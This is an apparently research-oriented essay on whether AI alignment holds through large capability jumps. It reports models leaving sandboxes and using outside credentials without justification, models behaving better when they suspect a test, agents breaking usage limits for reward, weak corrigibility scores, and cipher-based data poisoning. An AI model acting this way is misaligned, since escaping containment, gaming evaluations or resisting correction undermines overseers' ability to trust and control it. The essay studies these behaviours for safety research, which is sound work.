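The test separately measures whether the model reaches outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether it does so without a reasonable justification. The newest models have improved greatly on the last two but still reach outside quite often.

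| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Newest models (the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside | 39% | | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Used them without justification | 25.8% | 12.7% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Reached or tried to reach outside | | | 21–32% |

The first-row figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. They are probably higher than the second-row figures because they count all use, justified or not.

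Lost capability does not explain why the models became safer here. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for Firefox bugs.

Refusal fell in one of the same models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, as an agent without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models tested. It also helped with legitimate and borderline security work at the highest rate, so it may have become more willing to do security work of any kind. Alignment would therefore seem to have slipped between these generations if measured only by refusal, but to have improved greatly if measured only by the sandbox test.

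### Trait scores at OpenAI

The results for OpenAI's models are similarly mixed. The team behind the beneficial-trait training also tested released models on seven of its 15 traits, using conversations held back from training.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* reports that the overall score rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. Recent models remained relatively weak in corrigibility (staying open to correction and redirection) and metacognitive transparency (being open about their own reasoning and uncertainty). The weakness in corrigibility matters most for the sharp left turn, because corrigibility is close to the acceptance of shutdown that Soares expects to fail.

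Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, a good result on one alignment test only weakly predicted good results on others. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, compared with the −0.019 to 0.029 that chance would produce. The trait score had a higher average correlation with the other tests, at 0.25. Its strongest correlation was 0.85, with an internal test of factual accuracy. Stronger models tend to make fewer factual errors, so part of the rise in trait scores may reflect ability more than values.

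### Every generation gets new safety training

None of these comparisons shows that alignment persisted through a jump, because developers train each new model to be safe before they release it. Anthropic says it gave Mythos Preview substantial post-training to bring its behaviour into line with the company's constitution for Claude. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the model's system card come from the final version. If the capability gain had damaged an earlier disposition and later training had repaired it, the published scores would look the same.

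The sandbox results have the same problem. Anthropic isn't sure why its newer models did better, but its researchers think that training them to respect boundaries, through both example data and RL, may have contributed. The company now runs Siren before each release, partly to decide which behaviours to address. We would expect a fall like the one from 39% to 3.1% if developers had found a fault and trained against it. Outsiders can't check whether that happened, because the cards include little about training. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the training summary for Mythos 5.2 in a single sentence, which says that nothing meaningful had changed from earlier cards.

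Anthropic and OpenAI have built several successive models that were each much more capable than the last, and could still realign them so that they behaved well on most tests. That counts against the claim that alignment techniques stop working during a jump, at least for jumps of this size and if the techniques stayed broadly the same. It is much weaker evidence about larger jumps. The Mythos Preview card warns that, without further progress, Anthropic's current methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

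Anthropic also relies on continuity between generations when it argues that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale", in which case experience with earlier models would be a poor guide.

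A developer could use checkpoints it already has to test whether alignment persisted through a capability jump or was restored by further training. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the April version was far ahead, so a good part of the jump happened between two checkpoints of one model. Running the same alignment tests on checkpoints from before and after that jump would show whether behaviour got worse as hacking ability improved. It would also help to know how much safety training the model received in between.

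### Models that suspect a test

The scores would also be misleading if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Anthropic estimates how often this matters by examining a model's internal activations during an automated audit. A judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 received a 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

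AISI reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), where a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two figures measure different things, since a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it believes are real and 1% of those it believes are tests. If it suspects a test 30% of the time, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

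0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1% = 7.3%

A successor with exactly the same dispositions that suspects a test 96% of the time would score

0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 1% = 1.4%

The successor would seem five times better behaved without having changed at all, except in its ability to spot a test.

Test awareness is probably not the main reason for the improvement in the sandbox test. It shaped choices about as often in Opus 5.5 as in Mythos 5.1 (36% and 35%), yet unjustified use of outside resources fell from 12.7% to at most 1.6%. This comparison assumes that the audit figures for test awareness also hold in the sandbox scenarios, and they may not. Suspicion of a test could even increase unjustified use of outside resources, if a model decides that breaking out of a fake environment harms nobody.

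Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how common test awareness is but offers little estimate of how much it affects behaviour, in either direction. The card for Mythos Preview includes an experiment that could show this effect, by suppressing the internal representations of test awareness and running the test again.

Monitoring real work avoids part of the problem, since a model has less reason to suspect a test there. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The company was most worried about long tasks on networked systems, which were hard to test properly in a day.

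## How well do laboratory jumps stand in for a frontier jump?

A laboratory experiment can leave out the renewed safety training that obscures public results on frontier models. But laboratory jumps also differ from frontier jumps in other ways. Some of these differences make the test too harsh, so that safety fails more easily than it would at the frontier, and others make it too mild.

### One skill or many

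Most of the experiments taught a model one thing, such as a puzzle language, exam chemistry or web search, whereas frontier models tend to improve at many things together. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that benchmark scores correlate well even across domains. The gains aren't perfectly even, though. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes mentions hearing that early reasoning models got better at new science and maths problems but slightly worse at poetry.

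This difference makes laboratory tests too mild. A system in a sharp left turn would come to understand machines, people and its own situation, and could combine that knowledge. A model that has learned only to solve Manufactoria puzzles has gained nothing that would help it deceive anyone.

### How big the gains are

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year.

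Some developers have released versions of one model with and without reasoning training, which gives a rough idea of how much a single stage of training can add:

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Gain | Equivalent frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 | About 6 months |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking versions | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 | About 5 months |
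| o1-mini and o1 (largest single rise in the record, September 2024 to June 2026) | 136.6 | 142.7 | 6.0 | About 5 months |

Full-scale reasoning training can therefore produce a gain as large as the biggest step between record-holding models in that period. A 14-point rise would take Llama-3.1-8B from 115 to about 129, the level of GPT-4o. Most of the academic experiments produced far smaller gains, such as learning to complete 22% of a set of web tasks or scoring 12 points higher on an exam.

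An exact comparison is difficult because researchers rarely report how their training affects the index. Epoch AI relates the index to each benchmark with an S-shaped curve, which has the general form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ECI − m)))

where m is the index value at which a model would score 50% and k is the steepness of the curve. When Ren and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B-Base to reason, its score on a maths competition rose from 14.7% to 66.0%. That rise would be worth about 12 index points if k were 0.2 and about 5 if k were 0.5 (both values are invented). Scores for small models are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Llama-3.1-8B runs from 104 to 121, and in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* Epoch AI acknowledges that its coverage of smaller models is spottier.

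If larger capability gains put more strain on alignment, tests that use small laboratory gains are too mild. Nobody has measured how safety loss grows with the size of the gain.

### A patch or a new training run

Experimenters usually take a finished model and train it a little more on one kind of data, whereas frontier developers train a new model or run long stages of training on a broad mixture. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training on one narrow kind of data leaves traces in a model's activations that reveal what the data was about, and that mixing in pretraining data largely removes them.

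They studied 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some unusual trait. Some believed false facts, some had become broadly misaligned, and others were hiding a secret word. They came from seven open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. For each organism, the researchers:

1. ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through the organism and through the model it came from;
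2. recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five word fragments of each passage;
3. subtracted one model's average activations from the other's;
4. translated the difference into words, and separately added it to the organism's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

The difference revealed what the organism had learned, even though the web text was unrelated. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the translated words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model promoted high-growth shares.

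The team then gave these clues to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out each organism's training. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no detectable trace.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so the model can reduce its error by keeping that theme active all the time. When they removed the trace, all three models they tested got worse on the training data, and two of them got better on unrelated text. They warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic proxies for models with broader training.

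As a partial remedy, the researchers mixed unrelated web text into the training data. Adding one unrelated document for every ten on the topic weakened the trace considerably, and at a one-to-one ratio the agent generally failed to identify the objective. But mixing also made the models absorb the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The researchers say they can't rule out that other problems remain.

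A second team, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the way a quirk is trained into a model matters even when the resulting behaviour is the same. They gave models with one billion weights harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations. They made 61 organisms with seven training methods and matched how often each showed its quirk. Most methods modified a finished model, but one put the quirk into the data for OLMo's original preference tuning, as if the developers had trained the model that way from the start. Interpretability tools often had more trouble finding quirks introduced this way.

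Narrow training can also change a model in unintended ways. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that training on aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of a model's coherent answers misaligned, and that training on scatological preferences made 4.5% misaligned. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. Some of the damage in narrow experiments may therefore come from the narrowness of the training.

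Laboratory tests are probably too harsh, because training on repetitive data would overwrite more than training on a broad mixture would. This is an inference from how narrow training changes activations, since neither study of the traces it leaves measured refusal.

### Hidden abilities and new ones

Earlier research reviewed by Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects abilities from pretraining and rarely creates new ones. Safety training could already have affected those abilities, so experiments that only bring them out are too mild to test a jump to new ones. The Manufactoria puzzles, which Qwen couldn't solve in 128 attempts, come closer to testing a new ability.

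Unlocking latent skill does resemble one version of the sharp left turn, in which a system's existing abilities become far more useful once it gains one missing piece, such as an understanding of how its own training works. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models would be a good stand-in for that version.

### Smaller models

Small models can fail to show a danger because they can't learn the skill involved. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment in which Halawi and colleagues tried to teach models a cipher, then trained them on harmful examples written in it. GPT-4 learned the cipher and consistently gave harmful answers. GPT-3.5 failed to learn it, so a team that tested only the weaker model would have found nothing wrong.

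Greater size might also help trained alignment survive. The same paper notes that planted bad behaviour is harder to remove from larger models, and trained good behaviour might be too, though that doesn't follow automatically. Evidence on how size affects emergent misalignment is also mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found more of it in their largest models, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study that found no significant effect of size in any condition. It isn't clear in which direction using small models biases the results overall.

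### The model's understanding of its own situation

A model has to recognise a test before it can behave better because of it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models with two billion weights or fewer scored close to 0.5. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. Some models scored well by recognising the format of benchmark questions. When the researchers varied format and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622.

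A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, while training a base model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a more regular relationship with size in 15 models, but it left out the Qwen family because its results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no steady rise with size in Qwen 2.5. In Gemma 2, the internal signal weakened from 0.756 at two billion weights to 0.586 at 27 billion.

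A weak model's refusals are easier to take at face value because the model is less likely to be performing for the tester. But laboratory tests are too mild because, for the same reason, a weak model can't show the failure Soares fears most, in which a system behaves well until it understands that nobody can stop it.

Skill training might also make a model better at spotting tests, which could hide a loss of safety. Even small models respond to cues about whether a situation is real. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests fell by about 5 points when the prompt mentioned a grader and 6 when it described the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 points.

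### The case that laboratory tests are too harsh

One could argue that the laboratory results overstate the danger, because the models are small, the training is crude and nobody repeats the safety training afterwards.

The objection that the tested models are too small is the weakest, since nobody has shown that small models lose safety more easily, and the cipher experiment suggests that they can hide a problem. The objection that the training is crude is fair for many of the studies. Guo and colleagues raised one model's attack success rate to 85.7% with 100 ordinary examples, which taught it nothing useful. In an experiment by Alssum and colleagues, by contrast, stored safety examples prevented nearly all of the safety loss from maths training. With gentle training settings, Qwen2.5-7B doubled its chemistry score while its refusal rate fell by about two points.

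Laboratory jumps that omit safety training differ from frontier practice. Li and colleagues argue that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal or constraint during post-training and distillation, and the safest models in their study came from developers who probably did. Renewed safety training doesn't remove the problem entirely, because it can target only the failures that developers know about. Safety can also survive later training without being renewed. Most of the safety gain in Plaut's agents survived helpfulness training, although those agents barely gained any ability.

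### The case that they are too mild

The opposite complaint is that laboratory models have no broad strategic ability, nothing to gain from misbehaving and no abilities beyond those of their testers.

Byrnes thinks the missing ability is open-ended learning. If you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, and he expects future AIs to improve by themselves in the same way in every field.

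AI systems have settled famous conjectures since he wrote, but he had already set formal mathematics apart because a computer can check a proof, while no such checker exists for military strategy or running a business. In any case, none of the experiments let a small model keep learning by itself and then tested its safety.

The complaint that models have nothing to gain from misbehaving is true of some tests but not others. A model gets no benefit from answering a harmful question, but Shen's agents earned more reward by breaking a usage limit, and leaving the sandbox in Anthropic's Siren test helps a model finish its task. Those incentives apply only to a single task, whereas the sharp left turn involves a system that would better achieve almost any goal by avoiding shutdown.

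Laboratory models also don't become more capable than their testers. Most studies grade a small model's answers with a much stronger one, which can usually recognise harm. After a large frontier jump, a model might write a program or plan that neither a human nor the grading model could recognise as dangerous.

Complaints that laboratory jumps are too harsh are easier to address. A team can use better settings, add a control and repeat the safety training, all on a small model. Giving the model the strategic ability it lacks is harder, because a model with that ability would no longer be a safe stand-in.

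How much this matters depends on what would cause a frontier jump. In a passage quoted by *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Pope describes two routes to fast progress, AIs that do AI research and AIs that gather their own training data. He argues that early forms of both already exist, so researchers can use current systems to study the alignment risks. If he is right, researchers should be able to learn something about a strong version of the process from a weak one. If a jump came instead from the open-ended learning that Byrnes describes, present experiments would be testing a different process.

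### Which claims the experiments reach

A sharp left turn happens only if capabilities generalize far, earlier alignment techniques fail during the change, and humans cannot intervene. The experiments almost entirely address the second condition.

Laboratory jumps provide little evidence about how far capabilities generalize, because the experimenters choose which skill to add. The bouncing-ball experiment offers a little evidence, since the trained model did well on slightly harder problems and badly on much harder ones. Laboratory jumps provide even less evidence about intervening in a frontier jump, because the experimenters control the computer, can stop at any checkpoint and know roughly when to expect a change.

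Most of the experiments test whether a disposition survives new training, but the claim in question is that a technique stops working. A developer could apply the technique again after the jump. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, refusal collapsed but returned after ten safety examples, so the technique still worked even though the disposition had not survived. A stricter test would repeat the original safety training on the more capable model and look for failures that remain.

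### How far a result should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that current alignment techniques would fail in a frontier jump. How much a result should change that figure depends on how likely the result was if the techniques would fail and how likely it was if they would hold. By Bayes' rule,

new belief = 0.3 × a / (0.3 × a + 0.7 × b)

where a is the chance of seeing the result if the techniques would fail at the frontier, and b is its chance if they would hold.

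All the likelihoods here are invented. In a harsh test, with crude training and no control, safety falls 90% of the time if the techniques would fail at the frontier and 80% of the time if they would hold. In a mild test, with gentle training, a matched control and renewed safety training, safety falls 30% of the time if the techniques would fail at the frontier and 5% of the time if they would hold.

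| Test | Belief if safety falls | Belief if safety holds |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 33% | 18% |
| Mild | 72% | 24% |

If safety fails in the harsh test, we learn little, because it would probably fail there whether or not it would survive a frontier jump. We learn more if safety holds in the harsh test or fails in the mild one. The collapse of refusal after 100 ordinary examples resembles a failure in a harsh test, and its survival in the chemistry experiment is closer to safety holding in a mild one. Neither result should change a reader's view much.

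The update also applies to only one of the three claims. If the reader gives each of the other two a 50% chance and treats all three as independent, the chance of a full sharp left turn starts at 7.5%, then rises to 18% after the most alarming result in the table or drops to about 4% after the most reassuring. The claims probably aren't independent, because a jump that generalizes further may also be harder to stop.

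Readers can reasonably disagree about the likelihoods a and b. Soares expects good early results whether or not a sharp left turn is coming, so for him a and b are nearly equal and a reassuring experiment would barely change his view.

### Building a better stand-in

The most useful change would be a broad gain in ability. Full reasoning training on a mid-sized open model is the best available way to produce one, and the team could measure the gain on many benchmarks instead of one. The developer of a model such as OLMo, whose data and training stages are public, could add the skill during ordinary post-training, as Szablewski and colleagues did with their quirks.

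In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that published model organisms often conversed worse and reasoned less naturally than the models they came from, even when the planted behaviour worked perfectly. For teams that can only modify a finished model, they recommend preference tuning over training on example answers, and checks on general knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations.

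They also advise against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, because doing so lowered conversation quality and made reasoning less natural in one set of organisms. This is a caveat to the remedy proposed by Minder and colleagues, who tested web text rather than chat data. Either mixture could do harm, so the team should also test it on a control model.

Wang and colleagues also merge the trained model partway back towards the original:

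W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

W stands for the weights, and q runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully trained one). Merging restores much of the lost quality, but in a safety test it would also restore refusal and make the result look better than it was. A team could instead use the merge to test whether the new skill depends on the loss of safety. It doesn't if the model keeps most of that skill at a value of q where refusal has recovered.

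The test should measure several kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared eight models after training on 13 datasets with matched benign controls, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. After the capability gain, the team should repeat the original safety training and measure again, ideally on models of several sizes.

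Small experiments can also reproduce some of the missing danger. Researchers could give the model a chance to earn more reward by breaking a rule, without mentioning a test in its instructions. To imitate a system that is more capable than its testers, they could have a weaker model grade its answers and a stronger one check the grades. The harm that only the stronger grader caught would indicate how much an evaluation of a very capable model might miss. Researchers could also let a small model choose its own practice problems and keep what it learned for weeks, testing its safety at intervals. This would be a modest version of the learning that worries Byrnes.
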